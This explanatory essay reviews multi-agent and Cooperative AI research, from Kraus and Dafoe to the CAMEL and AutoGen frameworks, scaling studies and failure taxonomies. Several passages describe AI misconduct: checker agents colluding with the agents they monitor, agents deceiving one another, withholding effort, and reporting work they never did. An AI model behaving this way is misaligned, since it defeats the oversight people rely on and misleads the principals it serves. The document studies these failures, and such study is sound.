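On one of these views, the two fields handle successive parts of the same job. Research on multi-agent systems starts with self-interested agents and looks for conditions under which they will tell the truth and keep agreements. Distributed problem solving starts with agents that already do so and tries to get good results from them. One tool for the first part is the Clarke tax, a rule for group decisions that charges each participant for any loss its stated preferences cause the others, so that no participant can gain by exaggerating. Rules under which each party does best for itself by acting honestly or as intended are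 called incentive compatible. If this view is right, methods that work for a team can also work for agents with different owners, but only once something such as a payment rule gives those agents a reason to be honest.

On the remaining view, the two names describe research questions, and the same system can belong to either field. Durfee and Rosenschein compare two projects in which each agent draws up part of a joint plan and exchanges information about it with the others. In partial global planning, researchers studied how efficiently the agents coordinated and how well they coped with lost or delayed messages. Ephrati and Rosenschein worked on a similar task but ignored communication failures and studied what happened when some agents were manipulative or insincere. Roughly, distributed problem solving keeps the agents fixed and varies their environment, while research on multi-agent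 systems varies the agents and keeps the environment fixed. Durfee and Rosenschein warn that few projects fit this scheme perfectly.

The scheme is still useful for interpreting test results. Suppose the travel company's developers delete every tenth message between their agents and find that the agents still plan the trips correctly. The test shows that the team can cope with lost messages, but not what would happen if the searcher lied.

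Durfee and Rosenschein thought the distinction would help people choose methods. If one organisation controls a computer network and wants agents to manage it, methods from distributed problem solving suit the task. In an open system, where agents may have no reliable shared procedures, they thought it more promising to start from the agents' own preferences and work out how the agents might come to cooperate.

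### Kraus on mixed motives

Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, treated the level of cooperation as a scale. Agents at one end work towards the same goal, while agents at the other each try to maximise their own benefits. Between them are self-motivated agents that work together for a particular purpose. The level of cooperation was one of five dimensions she used to describe a problem. The others were whether the designers could agree on rules beforehand, how many agents there were, whether people took part, and the resources that communication and computation required.

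One of Kraus's examples is an online market in which every firm has a buying agent and a selling agent. When a selling agent deals with another firm's buying agent, each looks after its own firm, although both firms may gain from a sale. The same selling agent also works with its own firm's buying agent to increase the firm's profits.

Her transport examples show that separate people can also form a team. In one, the drivers of trucks, cranes and boats belong to a cooperative and share its earnings equally, so they all want the total to be as large as possible. In another, taxi drivers who own their cabs may join a coalition, but each does so for their own income.

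Kraus recommended game theory for small numbers of self-interested agents. For teams of up to a few dozen, she recommended operations research, which studies how to run organisations with scarce resources. For teams of hundreds, she used equations from physics, treating the agents as particles attracted to tasks.

In one application of game theory, a group of information servers must decide where to store new collections of data. Each server has its own interests, and no central controller can settle disputes. The servers take turns proposing an allocation, and the others can accept it, reject it or leave the negotiation. Delay leaves them all worse off. Kraus and her colleagues found stable strategies that led to efficient agreements without delay, and proved that the results were better than those of the fixed allocation policy then in use. The proof applies to servers that follow the agreed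 procedure and know what each outcome is worth to them.

Her program Diplomat had no such rules to rely on. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which nothing forces players to keep the alliances they form. Diplomat was itself a team, with a Ministry of Defence that made plans, a Foreign Office that negotiated, and three other modules. This division allowed the Ministry of Defence to consider any plan, because the other players would hear about it only if the Foreign Office told them. Diplomat also looked for agreements that were good for both sides, since a partner who did badly out of an alliance would be tempted to break it. In test games it showed an advantage over the people it negotiated with.

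### Cooperative AI and zero-sum games

Kraus called agents with a shared goal "cooperative" and placed them under distributed problem solving. Dafoe and colleagues gave the word a wider meaning in 2020 when they named Cooperative AI, which they defined as AI research that tries to help humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, whether or not the parties want the same thing. The field therefore covers more than teams, though a reader who knows only the older usage could easily assume otherwise. Dafoe and colleagues credit Kraus with arguing that researchers should study mixed motives as well as common interest.

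Their main complaint was about zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. These games are convenient for research because a player can find a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, but they give players no opportunity to learn to cooperate.

Dafoe and colleagues used a classification of very simple games, in which two players each choose between two actions, to show how unusual pure conflict is. If only the order of preference matters, each player can rank the four possible outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the labels on either player's two actions doesn't change the game, so every game appears four times among the 576, leaving 144 different games. Dafoe and colleagues note that the players have at least some interest in common in the overwhelming majority of these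 games.

The two players' rankings of the outcomes are exact opposites in only 6 of the 144 games and identical in another 6, so by this count pure conflict and pure teamwork are equally rare. The other 132 games have mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is relatively rare in real life too, but the classification can't establish this, because it doesn't show how often each kind of game occurs. For example, an owner can create common interest as often as they like by giving every agent the same reward.

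Dafoe and colleagues also looked at which papers researchers cite. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems by the kind of situation studied. Work on pure conflict received about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. They call the keywords a rough proxy, and most of the citations in every group went to other kinds of work, but the share for pure conflict was at least five times as large in the learning papers as in the economics papers.

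Dafoe and colleagues welcomed a move towards team games, where players have a common interest. These include Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints, and Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. They expected much research to study common interest, and wanted others to complement it with work on mixed motives, where problems of trust and commitment arise.

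### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

The agenda describes four kinds of capability that help agents cooperate, and illustrates them with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding** means predicting what others will do and knowing what they believe and want. A car needs to judge whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed it.
- **Communication** means sharing information and intentions, for example by warning the cars behind about debris on the road.
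- **Commitment** means making promises or threats that others can believe. A driver may let another car in only if that car will carry on across the lanes and not stay in front.
- **Institutions** are the rules, norms and organisations that shape behaviour, such as traffic conventions and congestion charges.

Members of a team also have to interpret words in the same way and receive each other's messages in time. A signal between Earth and Mars takes between 3 and 23 minutes, so engineers cannot steer a rover there in real time, even though it has no goal that conflicts with theirs. In a group with mixed motives, a sender may also gain by deceiving the receiver.

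The difference is greatest for commitment. Talk alone cannot solve the fact-checking dilemma, but an agent can solve it with a binding promise to check the other's fact if and only if the other does the same. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of American states that have agreed to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same commitment. Institutions can also solve a dilemma by changing what each party gains. A file-sharing service can slow downloads for users who share nothing.

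Agents can also use these skills to coerce. An agent that understands another's weaknesses can exploit them, and one that can make believable promises can usually make believable threats. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large, widespread improvements in these skills would do more good than harm. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They acknowledge that the outcome depends on who acquires the skills, and treat the hypothesis as a question for research.

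### One principal or several

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish between vertical and horizontal problems. A vertical problem involves a human principal and a machine that is supposed to serve them. The principal's wishes have priority, so researchers try to give the machine the same goals as the principal, or to keep it under control if that fails. If the goals match completely, the two have a pure common interest. Horizontal problems involve several principals. Dafoe and colleagues place these problems at "the heart" of Cooperative AI, which is why the field gives more attention to bargaining, trust and believable promises.

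An orchestrated team doesn't fit neatly into either category. The travel company's authority over its three agents is vertical. The agents also have to coordinate with each other, but only one principal's preferences count. The team still falls within the scope of Cooperative AI, but it isn't a central case.

Dafoe and colleagues preferred the name "Cooperative AI" to labels such as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" because it makes the purpose of the research clear. But they warned that without a precise scope it could acquire "an amorphous cloud of meaning" and come to include neighbouring ideas such as aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. They did not list teams of agents under a single owner as one of these ideas.

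### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Dafoe and colleagues organised their agenda mainly around the skills that cooperation requires. Hammond and colleagues instead classified the ways in which groups of agents can fail, by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

| Failure | What happens | Can it occur in a single-principal team? |
|---|---|---|
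| **Miscoordination** | Agents with the same objective act incompatibly | Yes |
| **Conflict** | Agents with partly different objectives miss an outcome that would be better for at least one of them and worse for none | Only if the agents' objectives differ despite their common owner |
| **Collusion** | Agents cooperate where they should not | Yes, if they work together against what their principal wants |

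Miscoordination is the typical failure of a team. Hammond and colleagues think that agents are most likely to have a common interest when a single principal deploys several of them on one task. A principal might do this because parts of the task must happen at the same time, the whole task is too complicated for one agent, or the others can carry on if one fails. Such agents can follow incompatible conventions, as the simulated drivers did. They can also have trouble learning from experience, because when several act at once, it may be unclear whose action caused a good or bad result.

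Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly than most people do. If the traveller and the hotel hold out so long that the booking falls through, that counts as a conflict, even if their agents are polite throughout. In another of their examples, a personal assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little flexibility, but if everyone did this, nobody could get a table. Agents with one owner can also have a conflict in this sense if the developer scores each of them only on its own report, as in the fact-checking dilemma.

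Collusion usually means that rivals secretly work together at someone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found a 28% rise in margins in markets with two competitors after German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues also apply the word to agents that were never rivals, if those agents share a goal that their principal does not. This wider use matters because some methods for making AI safer use one system to check another, and those methods can fail if the two systems cooperate. In the travel company's team, the checker would be colluding with the searcher if it approved bad bookings so that both could finish sooner.

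Hammond and colleagues present their attention to unwanted cooperation as a difference from earlier agendas. The difference is one of emphasis, because Dafoe and colleagues had already discussed collusion, including between pricing algorithms, as a possible harm. A clearer change is that Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that are largely independent of what the agents want, so they can affect teams too. One is network effects, where a small change in a few agents or their connections can greatly change how the whole group behaves. Another is private information, which can lead teammates to miscoordinate and rivals to deceive each other. Most of these dynamics had not yet emerged in February 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of the work.

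Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other, although it may persist where agents must decide in a split second or communication takes too many resources. They think conflict and collusion could get worse, because agents may become better at pursuing objectives that differ from the desired result.

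## How orchestration frameworks make language models work as a team

The machines in Smith's Contract Net helped each other because their designers programmed them to. Language models can play almost any role, from a helpful colleague to a hard bargainer, so a developer who wants several of them to work as a team has to instruct them to, usually in plain English. CAMEL and AutoGen, both from 2023, are early frameworks for doing this.

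### CAMEL: two roles and a loop

A chatbot that helps with a long task needs someone to keep telling it what to do next. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues gave that job to a second model. Their main example starts with a person who wants a trading bot for the stock market. The person supplies this idea and picks two roles, a stock trader and a Python programmer. The system then takes over:

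1. A model known as the task specifier turns the idea into a definite task. Here it proposes a bot that monitors what people write about a stock on social media and trades on the results. The person doesn't need to know enough about trading to write this.
2. The software sends a role prompt to each of two other models before they start talking. One becomes the "AI user", which plays the trader and gives instructions. The other becomes the "AI assistant", which plays the programmer and carries them out.
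3. The user agent writes one instruction, such as to install the necessary Python libraries. The assistant replies with a solution and asks for the next request.
4. The two agents repeat this exchange until the user agent decides that the task is complete or a stopping rule ends the conversation.

Li and colleagues also write the loop as equations. Iₜ is the instruction in round t, Sₜ is the solution, and Mₜ is the record of all instructions and solutions up to that round. U stands for the user agent and A for the assistant. The next round is then:

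Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}

The user agent reads the record and produces an instruction. The assistant reads the same record plus the new instruction and produces a solution, and the software adds the pair to the record. These equations describe only what each agent reads and which agent writes next. Unlike the models of games and teams, they have no reward functions.

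CAMEL gives both agents their goal in the prompts. Each prompt includes the sentence "We share a common interest in collaborating to successfully complete a task", followed by the task and an order never to forget it. This makes the benevolence assumption an explicit instruction. A real trader and the programmer they hired might argue over the fee or who should pay for late changes, but CAMEL's agents take on these jobs without the conflict of interest that usually comes with them.

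Authority in the conversation runs in one direction. The user agent always instructs, and the assistant may refuse only if it is unable to comply or has a physical, moral or legal reason, which it must explain. Only the user agent may declare the task complete. Developers can add a critic, either a person or another model, to choose between the agents' proposals or comment on them. The software can overrule both agents by ending the conversation, which it does if:

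- the user agent gives no instruction for three rounds
- the assistant starts giving instructions
- the user agent sends an agreed end-of-task marker
- either agent reaches the model's limit on the length of text
- the conversation reaches 40 messages, a limit that keeps costs down.

To test the method on a large scale, Li and colleagues had a model invent 50 roles for each side and ten tasks for every pair of roles, which produced 25,000 conversations. They then compared CAMEL's answers on 100 of the tasks with single replies from gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model that had also played both agents. People preferred CAMEL's answer in 76.3% of 453 votes and the single reply in 10.4%, and rated the rest as draws.

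The test conditions favoured the team, though. The agents could exchange dozens of messages before answering, while the lone model had one attempt. GPT-4, a stronger model, also wrote the summaries of CAMEL's conversations that the voters read. The votes therefore show that a long exchange with a good summary beat a single attempt, but they don't show that having two agents made the difference.

### AutoGen: the developer designs the conversation

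CAMEL fixes the order in which its agents speak. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a framework developed largely at Microsoft Research, lets the developer choose the order.

AutoGen's basic unit is the "conversable agent", which has a role and can send and receive messages. It may use a language model, a tool, a person's input or a mixture of these. Many applications need only two ready-made kinds. An assistant agent uses a model to write plans and code, and a user proxy agent runs the code and can ask a person for input.

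When an agent receives a message, it automatically generates a reply and sends it back, unless a stopping condition applies. To solve an equation, for example, the user proxy passes the problem to the assistant, which writes a short program. The proxy runs the program and returns the output or an error message. The assistant then corrects its program or gives the answer, along with an agreed word that ends the exchange.

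Larger groups can use a group chat manager, which repeatedly uses a language model to pick the next speaker, collects that agent's response and sends it to the other agents. In a pilot with 12 tasks, a prompt that framed the choice of speaker as role-play often led to more successes and fewer calls to the model than a prompt based only on the task.

The developer controls the agents partly through English prompts and partly through code. The prompts describe each agent's role and can include instructions, such as to fix its code if the last run produced an error. The code sets the maximum number of automatic replies, the rules for running tools and how often the agents must consult a person. Wu and colleagues advise developers to start with a person involved at every turn and let the agents run alone only once the system works well on a small scale.

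In one application built with an orchestration framework, one agent can overrule another. The application answers questions about supply chains, such as how costs would change if a supplier could no longer ship to a coffee roastery. A Commander agent passes the user's question to a Writer, which writes code to answer it. A Safeguard then checks whether the code is safe to run. If the Safeguard flags it as unsafe, the Commander sends it back to the Writer. The user's question sets the goal, but the developer decides how messages pass between the agents. The Safeguard can block the Writer only because of that arrangement, which the developer could change without the agents' agreement.

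The team identified unsafe code more accurately when separate agents wrote and checked the code. Wu and colleagues compared it with a single agent that did both jobs on 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. The team's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 8% higher with GPT-4 and 35% higher with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

Their best-known results, higher scores on standard benchmarks, are harder to interpret. AutoGen's two ready-made agents solved 69.48% of 5,000 mathematics problems, compared with 55.18% for GPT-4 on its own. But only the pair could run code, so code execution may explain much of the gain. Wu and colleagues themselves blamed a lack of tools when CAMEL could not solve most of the problems they gave it.

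AutoGen does not require its agents to have a common interest. In one demonstration, two agents play chess against each other while a third checks that their moves are legal. When Wu and colleagues removed the third agent and instead told the players to make sure that all moves were legal, illegal moves disrupted the game. The players have opposed goals but a single principal, like the chess company's two copies of its program.

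### How developers build teams now

Microsoft told customers that AutoGen would receive bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features, VentureBeat reported. AutoGen's successor is Microsoft Agent Framework, whose planned features for version 1.0 were complete by February 2026, according to Microsoft (2026).

In the new framework, a developer can lay out the work as a graph of agents and ordinary functions. Microsoft lists checkpoints and support for human involvement among the framework's features, so a long job can save its progress and wait for a person's approval. According to Microsoft's overview, agents can work one after another or at the same time, hand tasks to each other, or talk in a group. A fixed graph is more predictable than a group chat in which a model chooses the next speaker.

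Other developers use similar designs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five, each with its own weaknesses.

| Design | How the agents work together | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator and verifier** | One agent produces an answer, and another accepts it or sends it back with comments | A verifier without clear criteria approves everything |
| **Orchestrator and subagents** | A lead agent hands out short tasks and combines the results | Important details disappear as information passes through the lead agent |
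| **Agent team** | Long-running workers take tasks from a shared queue | Two workers make incompatible changes to the same file |
| **Message bus** | A router sends each message to the agents that have signed up for its topic | The router drops a message, and nobody notices that the work has stopped |
| **Shared state** | Agents read and write in a common store, without a coordinator | Agents keep responding to each other's notes without getting closer to an answer |

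Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses, and its Research feature has this design. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and starts subagents that search for different parts of the answer at the same time. It saves the plan separately because the software cuts the agent's conversation short if it exceeds 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each subagent has its own context (the text it can take into account at once) and returns only what seems most important. The lead agent can start more searches if the results are not good enough. At the end, another agent adds the citations.

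Every agent's goal therefore comes from the user's question, although the lead agent decides how to divide it and can do so badly. Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and that agents distracted each other with too many updates.

Some teams are now far larger. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by proving that a fluid which starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI organised the agents into groups and let them communicate within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

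OpenAI's staff asked some groups to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. OpenAI wanted the correct answer, so a proof from either side would have served it equally well. After nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them among the groups. The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens.

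Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions fit, because the mathematicians did not write the proof but could redirect thousands of agents without offering them anything in return. If the groups of agents had belonged to rival universities, each might have withheld its best ideas until it could publish them.

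Once people have set the goal, they can also leave the agents to work alone. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Cursor, which makes programming tools, had let a swarm of agents work on a web browser for a week without human intervention. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the result "kind of works".

### When a team does better than one agent

Large runs show what teams can achieve, but not whether a single agent could have done as well with the same resources. Anthropic's early figures for its Research feature illustrate this problem. A team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. In one example, asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and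 failed.

Anthropic did not hold token use equal when it compared a single agent with a team. By its figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In its analysis of a web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. That can be an advantage when the material is too long for one model's context, but it's different from an advantage that comes from cooperation itself.

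Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a fairer comparison. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, the same prompts and the same budget of reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per attempt. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and design. The teams had four designs:

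- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and the software puts their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with each other until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other some messages.

The results varied widely with the task. In the table below, percentages with a plus or minus sign show the change relative to the single agent's score.

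| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised, +80.8%) | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised, +9.2%) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised, +5.6%) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent, +1.7%) | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid, −2.1%) | −14.9% |
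| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid, −39.1%) | −70.0% |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. But teams do well when the work splits into parts that don't depend on each other. In financial analysis, for example, one agent can read the news about a merger while another studies the company's official filings and a third assesses the effect on its operations. The orchestrator then combines what they find.

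By contrast, a single agent making a wall in Minecraft looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in place and crafts the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. Only the third was necessary, and the other two used part of the budget on messages, which left less for planning. Across all the tasks, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3.

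As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. There is then less room for improvement, but the agents still have to spend effort on coordination. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the software and command-line tests. It did not hold for the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and the decentralised team still did slightly better. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the precise threshold suggests, because the effect behind the rule was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same set of tasks.

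They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' errors cause, not how often the teams fail. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Adding more agents did not always help, even where a team was useful. When Kim and colleagues varied team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse beyond that. In centralised teams, strong subagents were more valuable than a strong orchestrator.

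Newer models may change these numbers, and the experiment used far fewer tokens than OpenAI's 130 billion. OpenAI reported no single-agent attempt with the same number of tokens, so its proof doesn't show that a team uses them more efficiently. The experiment also measured success for a given number of tokens, not the time taken. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do about as much as one agent working at the same speed for 100 years. Someone who needs an answer within a week may therefore prefer a team, even if it uses more tokens.

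### How teams fail

Li and colleagues saw several kinds of failure in CAMEL's conversations. Sometimes the assistant began to give instructions and the user agent followed them. Both agents were the same model, and only their prompts kept them in different roles. In other conversations the assistant just repeated an instruction, or said it would do something and then didn't. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye. Every message called for a reply, so politeness alone could keep the conversation going. In some cases the agents wrote that they were in a loop but still couldn't get out of it.

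Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied such problems more systematically. They collected 1,642 records of complete runs from seven frameworks. Human experts read 150 of them closely and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure. The experts agreed well on how to apply the list, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the list to the larger collection. The failures fell into three groups:

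- **System design (44.2% of failures).** Agents repeated steps they had already completed (15.7%), did not recognise when to stop (12.4%) or ignored requirements of the task (11.8%). Less often, they lost part of the conversation's history (2.8%) or departed from their roles (1.5%).
- **Misalignment between agents (32.35%).** An agent's actions did not match its own reasoning (13.2%), the conversation drifted away from the task (7.4%), or an agent failed to ask about something unclear (6.8%). The rest included ignoring another agent's contribution and withholding useful information.
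- **Checking (23.5%).** Agents checked the work incorrectly (9.1%), checked only part of it or none of it (8.2%), or ended the task too early (6.2%).

"Misalignment" here means that the agents' work does not fit together, not that their goals differ. The word has the second meaning in discussions of whether an AI system shares its principal's goals.

Many of these failures come from the teams' designs. An agent can lose context because the software cuts off a long conversation or because another agent leaves an important detail out of its summary. In the travel company's team, the searcher might find a cheap flight that allows no checked luggage but report only the price and times. The planner would then build the trip around a flight that doesn't suit the customer. An orchestrator can also help with this problem. Kim and colleagues found that agents overlooked earlier information in 8.3%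 of cases in centralised teams, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

But every extra channel between agents is another place for misunderstandings. Kim and colleagues counted cases in which agents misread a message, clashed over who should do what, or had different ideas of the task's current state. These failures occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where agents communicated with both an orchestrator and each other. Independent teams had none, because their agents never communicated.

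Checking fails most easily when nobody has defined a correct result. Anthropic warns that a checker told only to decide whether the work is good will approve it. The travel company could tell its checker to compare the flight's arrival date with the first night at the hotel, and to add up the total price. These checks give a definite answer, and the checker can tell the planner exactly what to fix.

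Improving a framework's design can improve its results without a better model. Cemri and colleagues changed the design of ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, and kept the same underlying model. One set of changes raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points and another by 15.6.

### Why most of these failures are miscoordination

Cemri and colleagues describe a case in which a supervisor agent needed to log in to an account, and a phone agent knew that the username had to be a phone number. The phone agent did not mention this, the supervisor did not ask, and the login attempts kept failing. The phone agent gained nothing from its silence; it had failed to work out what the supervisor needed to know. If the two had worked for rival firms, the same silence might have been a tactic.

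Such failures therefore count as miscoordination, as do cases where two workers edit one file in incompatible ways, both agents try to give the instructions, or everyone assumes that someone else has checked the result. In each case, a clearer message or a better division of work would help, and no agent would have a reason to resist the change, unlike a hotel's agent that conceals its lowest price.

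Some of the 14 kinds of failure are not strictly coordination failures, because an agent working alone can also repeat a step, act against its own reasoning or stop too early. In a team, however, one agent's mistake often becomes a coordination problem because others rely on its work. If the searcher reports a booking it never made, the planner may arrange an airport transfer for a traveller who has no flight.

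*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents "failing incompetently" because they are unreliable from agents that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals in ways that harm the group. Most failures in the records Cemri and colleagues collected appear to be of the incompetent kind.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares this list of failures with those of agents that have separate principals and private information. Some failures occur in both settings, and others become more severe when the agents have separate principals. A few, such as losing the shared conversation history, depend on the agents being part of one process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own records. Other failures are missing from the original list because they can occur only between separate principals. The same act can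 also be a failure for one principal and a service to another. A searcher that hides a price from its own planner has failed its team, but a hotel's agent that hides its lowest price from a guest may be doing its job.

The records are limited evidence of the agents' motives. Cemri and colleagues classified what the agents did, and a skipped check looks the same in a transcript whether the checker overlooked it or deliberately withheld effort. Agents can withhold effort even when they all have the same owner.

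## How "multi-agent" and "cooperative" came to mean teamwork after 2023

CAMEL's prompts tell both agents that they share a common interest. In the CAMEL paper, Li and colleagues called this kind of work Cooperative AI. Dafoe and colleagues had given that name three years earlier to a field centred on people and organisations with differing interests. Surveys of language-model teams soon used the same vocabulary, and in 2025 researchers from the older field of multi-agent systems objected.

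### What Li and colleagues meant by Cooperative AI

In the CAMEL paper, Li and colleagues describe Cooperative AI as AI systems that work with people and other AI systems "to achieve common goals". Dafoe and colleagues had defined the field by joint welfare, which parties can improve even if they want different things. Bargaining between the traveller and the hotel fits that earlier definition. It fits the CAMEL definition only if getting a room booked counts as a common goal, and the two sides would still disagree about the price.

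For their definition, Li and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier on learning in "cooperative multiagent systems" and Michael Wooldridge's 2009 textbook *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*. Both works predate the Cooperative AI programme that Dafoe and colleagues announced in 2020, by which time "cooperative" already had a technical meaning. According to *Cooperation as a Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025), Boutilier used the term in 1999 for systems in which the designer can give all the agents a common way of coordinating and the agents have no reason to act strategically towards each other. Researchers who followed Boutilier applied it to agents with the same utility function, which makes them a team in the Dec-POMDP sense.

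Li and colleagues also cite the 2020 agenda, but for other points. They divide communication between agents into competitive and cooperative settings. Their competitive examples are programs that learned to play backgammon and Go, and their cooperative examples include the card game Hanabi and the 2020 agenda itself. This division leaves out mixed motives, which Dafoe and colleagues had treated as central to the field.

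Li and colleagues state that they study agents "under cooperative settings where they share common interests", which makes the scope of their results clear. The restriction is easier to miss in their discussion of what went wrong, where they present role flipping, repeated instructions, empty replies and endless thank-yous as evidence of "the complexity of cooperative AI development".

None of these problems involves a conflict of interest. Even an assistant that doesn't deliver the work it promised gains nothing by failing to do so. A student who learned the term from this passage might think that Cooperative AI is mainly about keeping chatbots on task.

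A later survey took the label further from its source. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* defines cooperation as agents aligning their individual objectives with a shared goal, which it writes as the union of all the agents' objectives:

O_collab = o₁ ∪ o₂ ∪ … ∪ oₙ

The survey then cites Dafoe and colleagues' 2020 agenda and Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* to support the claim that such cooperation helps with work a single agent could not do as well. That claim is about dividing up a task, whereas the 2020 agenda is mostly about principals who disagree, and *Foundations of Cooperative AI* bases its account on game theory. One loose citation in a long survey is weak evidence of what a field believes, but it illustrates how a term's meaning can narrow without anyone arguing that it should.

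### What the surveys count as a multi-agent system

Newcomers often take their definitions from surveys. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early one. *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed in December and reviewed 125 papers. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* appeared a month later. In September 2025, *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compared the new systems with older ones.

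| Survey | What the agents do | Where conflicting goals come in |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Specialised agents plan, discuss and decide together, either to solve problems or to simulate the world | "Competitive" is one of three styles of communication, beside "cooperative" and "debate" |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents interact and collaborate in a shared environment, to solve tasks, simulate situations or evaluate other agents | Examples include auctions and games with rival players |
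| *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* | Agents work together on "a common objective or set of objectives" | Competition is a type of collaboration, as is a mixture of the two called coopetition |
| Bădică and colleagues | Agents take on tasks that are too much for any one of them | Negotiation and bidding are among the ways of working together |

All four surveys make some room for conflicting goals, but in most of their examples a single developer or research group has set up the conflict. In one debate that *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* describes, two agents argue opposite sides of a question and try to persuade a third, which acts as judge. In another experiment, two agents manage simulated restaurants that compete for 50 customers. Each agent sees the other's menu and customer numbers from the day before, but no real owner stands to lose money.

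The definition in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* is the hardest to reconcile with conflict. The paper describes a shared objective as vital, but it also defines competition as agents putting their own objectives first, even if these clash. It resolves this by treating competition as a means to the collective goal. That makes sense for a debate, because the developer wants the better answer and doesn't mind which agent gives it. It doesn't make sense for the hotel and the traveller, because there is no developer above them who would be equally happy with either price.

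Coopetition is closer to what Dafoe and colleagues meant by mixed motives. The survey's main examples are two studies of simulated negotiations, in which agents with differing interests make trade-offs until they reach a deal. It notes that few studies have explored this type in depth. But the survey also applies the word to "mixture of experts", a design in which parts of one model compete to process each piece of input, even though these parts have no separate owners who could gain or lose.

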